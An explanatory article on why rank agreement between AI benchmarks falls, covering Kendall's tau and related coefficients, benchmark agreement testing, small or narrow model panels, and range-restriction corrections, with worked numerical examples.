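# Falling rank agreement among AI benchmarks: real decoupling, sampling artefacts and ceiling effects

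## What rank agreement is and why evaluators rely on it

Rank agreement is the degree to which two benchmarks put the same AI models in the same order. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on different models to compare them. Models that do well on one benchmark have tended to do well on others, so evaluators run a cheap benchmark and treat its ranking as a fair guide to the ranking a slower, more expensive one would give. Sometimes the two rankings become less similar. This may be because the abilities they test no longer go together across models, or only because the conditions of measurement have changed, and either cause can produce the same drop in correlation.

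*On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) defines a benchmark broadly, as a framework for assessing machine-learning models. Once many models have taken the same benchmark, someone usually makes a leaderboard, which *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) describes as a table of experiments that share a task, dataset and metric. A proxy benchmark is a cheap test whose results an evaluator uses in place of those from a costlier one. The trusted benchmark is the costlier or more realistic test that the proxy should track, and the model panel is the set of models with scores on both. These names vary between papers, and "target" can mean either test. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) calls the established test the "reference" and the test under examination the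 "target", while *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses "target" for the expensive test it aims to predict.

### Why a cheap test stands in for an expensive one

Evaluators rely on rank agreement mainly because running benchmarks is expensive. Older benchmarks consist mostly of short questions that a model answers in a single call. Agentic benchmarks, such as the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, let a model work over many steps, in which it reads files, runs commands, calls tools and revises its approach when something fails. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of one run at 163 dollars, with single tasks costing from 8 cents to 32 dollars, and the median cost of taking one agent through eight agentic benchmarks at roughly 800 dollars. Frontier models can cost far more. In the leaderboard records that *EarlyEval* (2026) draws on, one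 pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds images to the software tasks, costs over 1,000 dollars for two of three frontier models and over 2,200 dollars for the most expensive. Each pass scores only one configuration, so a team that wants to check dozens of versions during development must pay for dozens of passes.

Song and colleagues list per-item prices for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19, about 130 times as much as the 0.9 cents for a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These prices exclude the work of setting up the sandboxes and code repositories that agents need.

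They then asked how well cheap items can predict an expensive score. Their method, PACE, searches 19 non-agentic benchmarks for items on which the models' results correspond to their scores on the expensive benchmark, and fits a regression from a small subset of those items to the expensive score. A hundred items are enough to predict it well. They left out each of 14 models in turn, fitted the regression on the rest, and predicted the missing model's score. Across four agentic benchmarks, the mean error stayed under 4%, and the predictions put about 85% of model pairs in the right order, at less than 1% of the cost. This is a favourable case, because PACE chooses and weights its items to match the trusted score, whereas a GPQA score read off a leaderboard has not been fitted in this way.

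The more expensive measure can be something other than an ordinary benchmark score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At the index's launch, Epoch observed that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* similarly predicts the time horizon from Anthropic's internal version of the index. This link can be fragile. Anthropic had calculated the new model's value from 11 evaluations, where earlier launches used 25. All the plotted values shifted slightly, and the prediction needed a new fit. Developers and evaluators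 also rely on proxies when they argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and a misleading proxy can do more harm there.

Scores on a science quiz can help predict how well a model repairs software. Song and colleagues explain that software repair takes planning, code generation and verification, and that cheaper tests already measure each of those. Scores also follow a statistical pattern that does not depend on any particular list of skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension approximates the scores on 39 benchmarks well, so a model's ECI value alone predicts its individual scores closely. Such a dimension is called a general factor. If it nearly determines a model's rank on every benchmark, then any benchmark that measures it accurately can stand in for the others, at least for ranking.

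### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. It works on pairs. Take any two models from the panel. If both benchmarks put the same one ahead, the pair is concordant; if the benchmarks put them in opposite orders, the pair is discordant. A panel of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

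tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Identical orders give a tau of 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Penn State's course notes, *Kendall Tau-b Correlation Coefficient*, describe tau as the probability that a random pair is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant.

When there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average tau of 0.52, which rose to 0.76 after they gave every model the same training for each test. This means that the share of pairs in agreement rose from 76% to 88%. Sixty-one models make 1,830 pairs, so the number of reversals fell from about 440 to about 220. Tossing a coin for each pair would get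 half of them right, so a tau of 0.52 is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Conversely, PACE orders 85% of pairs correctly, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.7.

Tau does not depend on how far apart two models score or where they sit in the table. A reversal between models a tenth of a point apart lowers tau as much as a reversal between models forty points apart, whether it occurs at the top or the bottom.

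### A worked example

Suppose that five models have these (invented) scores:

| Model | Proxy score | Proxy rank | Trusted score | Trusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 60 | 3 |
| C | 79 | 3 | 61 | 2 |
| D | 50 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| E | 49 | 5 | 21 | 4 |

The proxy orders the models A, B, C, D, E, and the trusted benchmark orders them A, C, B, E, D. Of the ten pairs, only B–C and D–E are discordant, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If we drop D and E, three pairs remain and only B–C is discordant, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The benchmarks and the models' scores have not changed, but an evaluator who compared all five models last year and only the top three this year would report that agreement had nearly halved.

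Something similar happens with real data. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined two rankings of 75 retrieval systems, one based on human relevance judgements and the other on a language model's. Tau was 0.89 for all 75 systems but 0.84 without the weakest 15, because any evaluation can easily tell very weak systems from the rest. At 0.84, the two rankings put about 8% of pairs of systems in opposite orders.

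The example also shows how coarse tau is on a small panel. With three models it can take only four values (−1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1), so a single reversal lowers it from 1 to 0.33. With five models, each reversal lowers it by 0.2. Small panels are not rare in the literature. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) correlated question-answering benchmarks and dialogue games with tests of single cognitive skills over eight open-weight models. Eight models make 28 pairs, so each reversal changes tau by 0.07.

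### Ties, and the other two coefficients

Two models often get the same score, particularly on a short test. Such a pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the plain formula (tau-a) still counts it in the denominator. As a result tau-a cannot reach 1 when there are ties, even if the two benchmarks tie exactly the same models; *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that it may understate the correlation for this reason. The usual correction is tau-b:

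tau-b = (C − D) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)),

where n₀ is the total number of pairs, n₁ the number tied on the first benchmark and n₂ the number tied on the second. If there are no ties, it reduces to tau-a. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses tau-b throughout because ties are common when one ranks language models, and tau-b is also the default in SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing. Many values that papers report simply as "Kendall's tau" are therefore probably tau-b.

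If B and C in the example tie on the proxy at 80, the tie removes one of the two reversals. That leaves eight concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so tau-b rises from 0.6 to 7/√(9 × 10), or 0.74. If A and B tie at 85 instead, the tie removes a pair that both benchmarks had ranked in the same order, and tau-b falls to 0.53. Ties can therefore raise or lower the measured agreement, and once there are many of them, the conversion into a percentage of pairs is no longer exact.

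Spearman's coefficient is the other common measure of rank agreement. It applies the ordinary correlation formula to the ranks, so one long move lowers it more than several short ones. For the five models above it is 0.8, against a tau of 0.6. If the trusted benchmark had ordered them A, B, D, E, C, two pairs would still be discordant and tau would still be 0.6, but Spearman's coefficient would drop to 0.7 because C would have fallen two places.

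Pearson's coefficient uses the scores and measures how close they come to a straight line. In the example it is above 0.99, even though the two tests rank one pair of models in five in opposite orders. It is this high because the models that swap places are only a point apart, and by far the largest gap on both tests is between the top three and the bottom two. Epoch AI chose Spearman's coefficient over Pearson's to compare benchmarks because scores rise unevenly and flatten near the maximum, so two benchmarks can be closely related without their scores falling on a straight line.

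A value of 0.8 therefore means different things depending on the coefficient. Perlitz and colleagues studied benchmark agreement testing (BAT), the practice of checking a benchmark by correlating its model scores or ranks with those of established benchmarks. They found Pearson's coefficient roughly 0.2 above tau on the same data. Under their fitted line, Pearson = 0.86 × tau + 0.21, the gap narrows as agreement rises and is about 0.13 at a tau of 0.6.

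### How strongly benchmarks agree

The most convenient baseline is Epoch AI's comparison of the benchmarks in its database, which includes only benchmarks that share at least five models with each of the others. The median Spearman correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. (One passage swaps the last two figures, but Epoch AI's newsletter confirms that the higher one is for benchmarks in the same category. The number of benchmarks is given as 17 in one place and 15 in another; the newsletter has 15.) Epoch AI cautions that a wide span of release dates raises these correlations.

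If one assumes that scores on the two benchmarks are jointly normal, one can convert a Spearman correlation into tau, and tau into the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order. The conversion is rough, especially for small panels. A Spearman correlation of 0.73 becomes a tau of about 0.54, or 77 pairs in 100 in the same order. The figure is about 80 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and about 75 for benchmarks in different categories.

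The conversion also removes an apparent conflict. Epoch AI describes its 0.73 as a high degree of agreement, while Zhang and colleagues describe their 0.52 as modest and a problem for anyone choosing a model. After conversion, the two results are almost the same, with 77 and 76 pairs in 100 ranked in the same order. This may be partly luck, since the results come from different models and benchmarks, and one is a median and the other a mean. But much of the difference in tone comes from the use of different coefficients and from what each group hoped to do with the ranking. Agreement on about three pairs in four is plenty for separating strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two models ranked next to each other.

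Agreement between individual pairs of benchmarks varies widely around such averages. Among mathematics benchmarks, *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.99 between OlympiadBench and OmniMath and 0.88 between MATH-500 and a set of AMC competition problems, but only about 0.62 to 0.71 between AIME 2024 and the others. It attributes the lower values to the unusual difficulty of AIME. That may be right, but AIME also has only 30 problems a year, and a short test ranks models less reliably whatever its difficulty.

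*AgentVQA* (2026), a newer and less certain case, is a benchmark of visual tasks for agents. Its Spearman correlations are 0.67 with MMMU-Pro and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, two established visual benchmarks, and 0.59 with GPQA Diamond. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, comes second on AgentVQA and MMMU-Pro but fifth on GPQA Diamond. According to the paper, these shifts confirm that general visual reasoning does not reliably predict competence as an agent. This reading has some support, because AgentVQA's spatial-planning tasks rank 12 models in almost the same order as an interactive test of physical tasks does. That correlation is 0.895, which would be unlikely if the benchmark were merely noisy. However, the low correlations come from a subset of the models and only 150 to 250 questions from each established benchmark. Using few models or questions could lower a correlation even if the underlying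 abilities were perfectly correlated.

When a proxy stops tracking the benchmark it stands in for, evaluators face the same difficulty in telling whether the cause is a different panel of models, noise, a ceiling on the scores, unequal training for the test, or a real separation of capabilities.

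## How benchmark agreement testing works

Most published figures for rank agreement come from benchmark agreement testing, often as a short passage in a paper that introduces a new benchmark. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference, an established benchmark whose ranking people already trust.
2. Find the models that have scores on both benchmarks.
3. Compute a correlation coefficient over those models.
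4. Compare the coefficient with a threshold, and conclude that the benchmarks agree or that they do not.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) is a typical case. It introduces ArxivRollBench, a set of private tests in which models put pieces of text in order, fill gaps or predict what comes next. It compares the results with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and vote for the better one. The paper reports Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, with Spearman values of up to 0.70, and concludes that the tests measure the models' real abilities. The 0.70 is the highest value among several kinds of task, and even at that level the two rankings put roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders.

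Researchers make a choice at each step, and a different choice can change the result substantially, even with the same models. If agreement is lower in a later paper than in an earlier one, different choices may be the only reason.

### Two opposite uses of the same number

Researchers hope for a high correlation when they want a cheap substitute for an expensive test, and for a low one when they want to show that a new benchmark measures something existing ones miss. Social scientists call these two aims convergent validity (tests of the same thing should agree) and discriminant validity (tests of different things should agree less).

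Some papers use correlations with existing rankings to argue both that a new ranking is reliable and that it adds something new. *League of LLMs* (2025), which ranks models by having them evaluate one another, reports Spearman correlations of 0.71 to 0.93 with five established rankings in mathematics and programming. It presents these correlations as evidence that its own rankings are reliable, and the remaining discrepancies as a sign that they complement the established ones.

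*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites much lower correlations as evidence of novelty and describes them as a complementary signal. Ten models wrote questions aimed at one another's weaknesses, and each model's rating combines its results as questioner and answerer. The ratings have a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with Chatbot Arena, 0.31 with the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and −0.02 with Auto-Arena, where models debate each other. Noise in LivingArena's own ranking is probably not the main cause, because the order of the ten models barely changed (a correlation of 0.96) when the tournament was enlarged to 18. But ten models are too few to estimate correlations with other benchmarks precisely. An approximate 95% interval around 0.41 runs from −0.3 to 0.8, which includes the 0.70 correlation with Chatbot Arena that ArxivRollBench's developers took as a sign of agreement. The settings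 may matter too. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off and came ninth, and if its score on a reference benchmark comes from a run with reasoning on, part of the disagreement is between two configurations of one model.

If researchers treat high agreement with other benchmarks as evidence that a benchmark is valid, and low agreement as evidence that it measures something new, no result can count against it. They can avoid this by stating, before computing agreement, whether the benchmark's purpose requires it to be high or low.

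Perlitz and colleagues warn against concluding from high agreement that two benchmarks measure the same qualities, because strong models tend to be strong at many different tasks. A test of one ability can therefore rank models much as a test of another does, for as long as developers improve both abilities together. *BenchScope* (2026), for example, finds a Spearman correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, across the thousands of models on an open leaderboard, and calls the pair redundant. The two are redundant for ranking models like those, but they may still measure different abilities.

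In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. Because hardly any benchmark has been properly validated, they treated none as the standard. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then compared correlations within groups with those between groups. For most capability concepts the two were about equally high, so a reasoning benchmark agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks. High agreement with an established reasoning test is therefore weak evidence that a new test measures reasoning in particular. They also found that BBQ, which developers often report as their only measure of social bias, seems to be mislabelled, because accuracy on it correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.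 The correct answer to many BBQ questions is "not answerable", and a model can miss that through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice.

Low correlation is one kind of evidence that a benchmark measures something new, but there are other kinds, and they can conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies two tests to a group of economic benchmarks for frontier models. The structural test checks whether the group forms its own factor after accounting for what it shares with every other benchmark. The predictive test checks whether several factors predict a left-out benchmark better than a single general index does. The two tests gave opposite results, and the paper argues that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which test the claim rests on.

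### The choice of reference

Perlitz and colleagues first posted their study of benchmark agreement testing (BAT) in July 2024, using data up to January of that year. Developers have since replaced the models it covered, but researchers still face the same choices, such as which reference benchmark to use. AlpacaEval v2, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, had an agreement score of 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and 0.82 with Chatbot Arena. All three use open-ended requests, so a researcher could justify either MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena as the reference. Earlier work had used cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.8 for acceptable agreement, and AlpacaEval v2 meets both only when Chatbot Arena is the reference. With MT-Bench, it meets neither.

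Later papers show an even wider spread. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human behaviour, reports these Pearson correlations with five references:

| Reference | Pearson's coefficient |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.86 |
| IFEval | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.71 |
| OTIS AIME | 0.48 |

Reported alone, the top row would suggest that simulating people is almost the same skill as answering exam questions, while the bottom row, from a set of competition mathematics problems, would suggest that it is a fairly distinct ability. The rows may also cover different models, because *SimBench* took the reference scores from developers' reports and public leaderboards and used whichever models had them.

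*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of multi-turn conversation in European languages, finds a tau of 0.60 with LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena), 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of web browsing. It makes sense that agreement is highest with LMArena, which also ranks models on conversation. But the comparison covers only five models, so reversing three more pairs is enough to lower tau from 0.60 to 0.00. The paper rightly calls the values descriptive rather than significant. With five models and no ties, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal reaches significance at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. Five is also the smallest number of shared models that Perlitz and colleagues accepted.

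A new benchmark can agree with a reference benchmark because the two are scored the same way rather than because they test the same concept. Desai and colleagues modelled the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from two features: whether the pair shared a concept, and whether it shared a scoring format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text graded by a language model). Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by a language model or not, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of shared concept disappeared. A new benchmark graded by a language model will therefore tend to agree with an established one graded the same way, and choosing that one as the reference inflates the measured agreement.

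Agreement also depends on how the benchmarks are run. *ABCD* (2026) compares the same pairs of benchmarks under a standard protocol and under one meant to reduce evaluation biases. Most correlations barely changed. Under the second protocol, however, GPQA agreed more closely with two easier question sets, ARC and CSQA, while the multilingual benchmark INCLUDE agreed less with the English ones. *ABCD* interprets the drop for INCLUDE as a real difference between English and multilingual ability that shared artefacts had hidden. If so, better measurement can lower the agreement between two benchmarks, and a fall after a protocol change does not necessarily mean that either benchmark has become worse.

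### The coefficient and the cut-off

An agreement threshold should specify its coefficient, because the same two benchmarks can pass on one coefficient and fail on another. A 2023 study of compositionality benchmarks, for example, applied a cut-off of 0.7 to tau. On the line fitted by Perlitz and colleagues, a tau of only 0.57 corresponds to a Pearson coefficient of 0.7. Two benchmarks with a tau between 0.57 and 0.70 would therefore fail the study's test, but would usually pass if the same cut-off were applied to Pearson's coefficient. At a cut-off of 0.8, the same happens for a tau between about 0.69 and 0.80. A researcher could use the line to convert a threshold, but it is an average over many pairs of benchmarks and may be well off for any particular pair.

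Even with a single coefficient, a yes-or-no verdict hides how uncertain the estimate is. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that public leaderboards for AI agents do not reliably predict rankings on hidden tests, and it specifies in advance that a correlation of 0.85 would count against this view. It then plots published correlations with their 95% intervals. One correlation, from a sample of 20, is 0.69, clearly below 0.85, but its interval of about 0.35 to 0.87 just includes that value. The paper therefore describes the evidence as consistent with its position but not strong enough to confirm it.

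### An aggregate reference and a relative threshold

Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining several reference benchmarks into an aggregate, so that the result depends less on any one of them. They average win rates rather than raw scores, because 60% may be an excellent result on one benchmark and a poor one on another. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of the other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average of these shares over all the benchmarks in the aggregate.

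However, a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose A beats B on one benchmark and B beats A on another, so they tie overall. If a third model then scores between A and B on the first benchmark and below both on the second, A's mean win rate becomes 0.75 and B's 0.5, although neither model's scores have changed. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a package from a Max Planck department that is separate from Perlitz and colleagues' tool of the same name, measures this kind of sensitivity. Its developers describe a trade-off in which the more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the more its ranking responds to irrelevant changes, such as the addition of weak models. An aggregate of very different reference benchmarks would be especially sensitive to such changes.

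For the threshold, Perlitz and colleagues replace the fixed number with a comparison. They look at how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference, and compute

z = (a − m) / s,

where a is the new benchmark's agreement with the reference, m the mean agreement of the other benchmarks and s their standard deviation. A z-score above −1 counts as agreement. This removes much of the difficulty over coefficients, because if Pearson's values run about 0.2 higher than tau for every benchmark, both a and m rise and z stays about the same. When they combined all their recommendations, including those on the selection of models, the standard deviation of BAT results fell from 0.31 to 0.10. With a roughly normal spread, two results drawn at random would differ by about 0.35 on average before the change and by about 0.11 after it. That is a large gain in consistency. It does not show that the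 results are more correct, since researchers who all use the same poor reference will also get consistent answers.

The relative threshold can keep passing a proxy whose agreement with the aggregate has fallen, as long as the established benchmarks' agreement has fallen too. Suppose that established benchmarks agree with the aggregate at a mean tau of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that a proxy agrees with it at 0.70 (all these figures are invented). The proxy's z-score is −0.5, so it passes. Two years later, the mean has fallen to 0.45 and the proxy's tau to 0.40, while the standard deviation is unchanged. The z-score is still −0.5, so the proxy still passes, but it now orders only 70% of model pairs as the aggregate does, down from 85%. If agreement falls more for some benchmarks than for others, the standard deviation also grows, which makes the rule more lenient. At a standard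 deviation of 0.20, even a tau of 0.26 would pass.

The rule can also reject an adequate proxy. If established benchmarks have a mean agreement of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a proxy with an agreement of 0.93 fails, even though 0.93 is high enough for nearly any purpose.

Anyone who tracks agreement over time should therefore report the raw coefficient alongside the z-score, and also calculate later z-scores using the earlier mean and standard deviation. In the example, the proxy's later z-score would be −3.5 when calculated this way. If the raw coefficient falls while the ordinary z-score holds steady, that suggests a cause affecting all the benchmarks, whereas a fall in both suggests a problem with the proxy itself.

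Keeping the reference fixed requires old data, and IBM's *BenchBench Package*, built by Perlitz and colleagues, provides some of it. A user chooses the reference benchmarks, evaluates the models that the package suggests, enters the scores and receives a report on agreement. Contributors add each new benchmark as a file whose name gives the source and snapshot date. The package's public leaderboard ranks benchmarks by their agreement with an aggregate, over random subsets of 20 models. Adding a benchmark to the aggregate can change the results, so another benchmark may appear to lose agreement between two visits because the reference has changed.

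### Agreement within one domain

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, score each benchmark by its average tau with the other benchmarks in its domain, which is simpler than using a single reference. They call an average above 0.7 high, one from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and one below 0.4 low. They tested 15 benchmarks in three domains on 11 open-weight models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

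In the paper's scores, OlympiadBench and OmniMath put the 11 models in the same order, except that two models tie on OlympiadBench at 61.8%. That tie is why the tau between the two benchmarks is 0.99 rather than 1. A single reversal among the 55 pairs would have lowered it to 0.96.

AIME 2024's tau with the other four mathematics sets averages 0.67 in the paper's table of pairwise correlations, but the summary table gives the same average as 0.52. Recomputing tau-b from the scores listed for the 11 models gives values from 0.50 to 0.69, with an average of 0.59. Qian and colleagues also ran three base models (models without instruction training) as a check, and if the pairwise table includes them, that might explain its higher values. All three averages are moderate on the paper's scale, but the uncertainty is much larger than the differences between them. The bootstrap interval for AIME's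 average runs from 0.39 to 0.88, which covers part of the low band, all of the moderate band and much of the high band.

Outside mathematics, the pairwise values range from 0.56 to 0.85 for general reasoning and from 0.43 to 0.80 for knowledge and understanding. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern with far more models. IFEval and IFBench, which both test whether models follow instructions, have a tau of 0.75, but IFEval agrees slightly better with EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, at 0.80. With so few models, the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that tests of the same skill agree best with each other.

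Qian and colleagues acknowledge that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular. If most tests in a domain share a flaw, the one without it will get the lowest score for consistency. They try to limit the problem by using widely adopted benchmarks and adding two measures that don't rely on other benchmarks. One measures how well a benchmark separates models, and the other measures how often a smaller model succeeds where a larger one from the same family fails.

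### When agreement is the target

Another problem arises when developers build a proxy to agree with a reference. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an AI agent up to 16 hours to write a cheap benchmark that reproduces the ranking from an expensive one. The agent sees the expensive benchmark's scores for some of the models, tests its draft on those models and receives a report on the agreement. It can then rewrite tasks or the scoring code if the draft ranks two models in the wrong order. High agreement on these models proves little, because the agent revised the benchmark to produce it.

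A benchmark that agrees with its reference on one set of models may not do so on another. Zhu and colleagues therefore withhold some models until the agent has submitted its benchmark, and then collect new answers from every model. They report the share of model pairs that the new benchmark puts in the right order, with one figure for pairs of models the agent worked with and another for pairs that include a withheld model. They leave out pairs that tie on the reference and count a tie on the new benchmark as an error, so a coarse test gains nothing by giving many models the same score. They also check the scores themselves, because a benchmark can rank every model correctly and still score them all 20 points too low, which would mislead anyone who acts on a score level.

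## How the choice of models changes the correlation

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on which models are compared, and these are usually whichever models happen to have scores on both. The correlation is erratic when there are few models and low when the models are similarly strong. If one or two models are far weaker than the rest, or if the models span many years or sizes, the correlation is usually higher than it would be among comparable models.

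### Too few models

Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly computed tau on random subsets of models. For the smallest subsets, the standard deviation of tau across subsets approached 0.25. The tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. At 0.65, the two benchmarks rank more than one in six pairs of models in opposite orders, compared with almost none at 0.99. A researcher using a cut-off of 0.7 could therefore have reported either agreement or disagreement between the benchmarks.

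Choosing models at random adds noise to tau but does not bias it, so the average tau over many small random panels is the same as over large ones. Small panels alone are therefore unlikely to produce a steady decline over many measurements, but they can easily produce a drop between two. If two independent panels each give a tau with a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between the two taus has a standard deviation of 0.35. A fall of 0.2 or more would then occur over a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

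For two unrelated rankings of n models without ties, the standard deviation of tau is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

When two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau is 0.41 for 5 models, 0.25 for 10, 0.16 for 20 and 0.10 for 50. It is smaller when the rankings agree, but it still shrinks slowly as models are added. Perlitz and colleagues advise using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods. Following this advice alone cut the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.20, while each of their other two recommendations cut it to 0.23.

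*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows this advice with 15 models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and including near neighbours such as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The paper puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. That matches Spearman's coefficient; for tau, the formula above gives 0.19. The paper concludes that 15 models are enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. That is fair, but 15 is too few to detect a drop from 0.7 to 0.5.

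### Models too close in strength

Perlitz and colleagues then repeated the sampling with models adjacent in the ranking, such as those in places three to seven, instead of random models. Adjacent models gave a lower tau than the same number of random models, and the gap widened as the subsets shrank. Adjacent models have similar scores, so a little noise, or a slight difference in what the benchmarks test, is enough to change their order.

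Two benchmarks often agree well over a wide range of models but poorly over the few at the top, which matters most to people choosing among the best models. According to Perlitz and colleagues, the top three models are almost never in the same order across benchmarks. They recommend reporting agreement at several resolutions, for instance over runs of 5, 10 and 20 consecutively ranked models.

In an appendix, Perlitz and colleagues report a tau of just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. Agreement is therefore lowest in the middle, although one of their figure captions implies that it falls steadily towards the top of the ranking. The weakest models also have the most widely spread scores, which probably explains part of their higher agreement. However, spread did not account for the difference between the middle and the top, and Perlitz and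 colleagues warn against strong conclusions such as a general rule to exclude older models.

### Range restriction

Range restriction is the fall in a correlation that comes from looking only at models of similar strength. In *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (2006), Hunter, Schmidt and Le, who study the selection of staff and students, trace the work on calculating its size back to Karl Pearson in 1903. In that field, for example, a university that admits only applicants with high test scores can compare those scores with later grades only for the students it admitted. The correlation among them understates how well the test would predict grades among all applicants.

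The same reasoning applies to a proxy and a trusted benchmark. Let r be their Pearson correlation over the full panel, with both scores standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The best straight-line prediction of a model's trusted score is r times its proxy score, and the scatter around that line has variance 1 − r².

Now keep only the models with high proxy scores. Let u be the standard deviation of the proxy scores among the models that remain, divided by the standard deviation in the full panel. The line and the scatter around it stay the same, because the selection looked only at the proxy. Three quantities change:

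- The variance of the proxy score falls from 1 to u².
- The covariance of the two scores falls from r to ru².
- The variance of the trusted score falls from 1 to r²u² + 1 − r².

A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the new correlation is

r' = ru² / (u√(1 − r² + r²u²)) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

When the evaluator selects models on the proxy score, the variance in the trusted score that the proxy doesn't predict stays at 1 − r², but the variance it does predict shrinks from r² to r²u². If the evaluator selects on the trusted score instead, the same formula holds with the two benchmarks swapped.

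Suppose r = 0.9 for the full panel and only the top 10% of models on the proxy are kept. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, u is about 0.41, so r' = (0.9 × 0.41) / √(0.19 + 0.81 × 0.17), or about 0.65. For jointly normal scores, tau = (2/π) arcsin r, which gives a tau of about 0.71 for the full panel and 0.45 for the top tenth. The share of pairs in the same order falls from 86% to 72%, so the proportion of reversals doubles. The models and tests are unchanged, and the drop would occur even if the scores had no noise.

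The last step is approximate because the scores are no longer normally distributed after the selection. Most of the remaining models score just above the cutoff, and a few score well above it. Calculating tau directly for this skewed distribution gives about 0.41, so the approximation slightly understates the fall in tau.

With the same r of 0.9, less severe selection gives these values:

| Models kept | u | Pearson's coefficient | Approximate tau |
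|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Top quarter | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Removing the weaker half of the models accounts for more than half of the total fall in tau, so agreement can drop noticeably even when a leaderboard isn't limited to the very best models.

*Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter on this kind of selection, has an example with real scores from two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation is 0.66 among everyone in the cleaned data and 0.43 among those who scored above 1,200 on the SAT. With the chapter's value of u, 0.51, the formula predicts 0.41. Among those who also scored above 29 on the ACT, the correlation drops to 0.25. A panel of frontier models may be more like this last group, since models are usually called frontier for doing well on many tests.

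### Correcting for a narrow panel

One can run the formula backwards to estimate the correlation in the full panel. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the usual version, known as Thorndike's Case 2. If r is now the correlation in the narrow panel, s the standard deviation there and S the standard deviation in the full panel, the full correlation is

R = (rS/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²).

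In the worked case, the correction raises the correlation from 0.65 back to 0.90. Gross and Fleischman list the correction's assumptions in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*. The trusted score must rise linearly with the proxy, with equal scatter at every proxy value, and selection must depend on the proxy alone.

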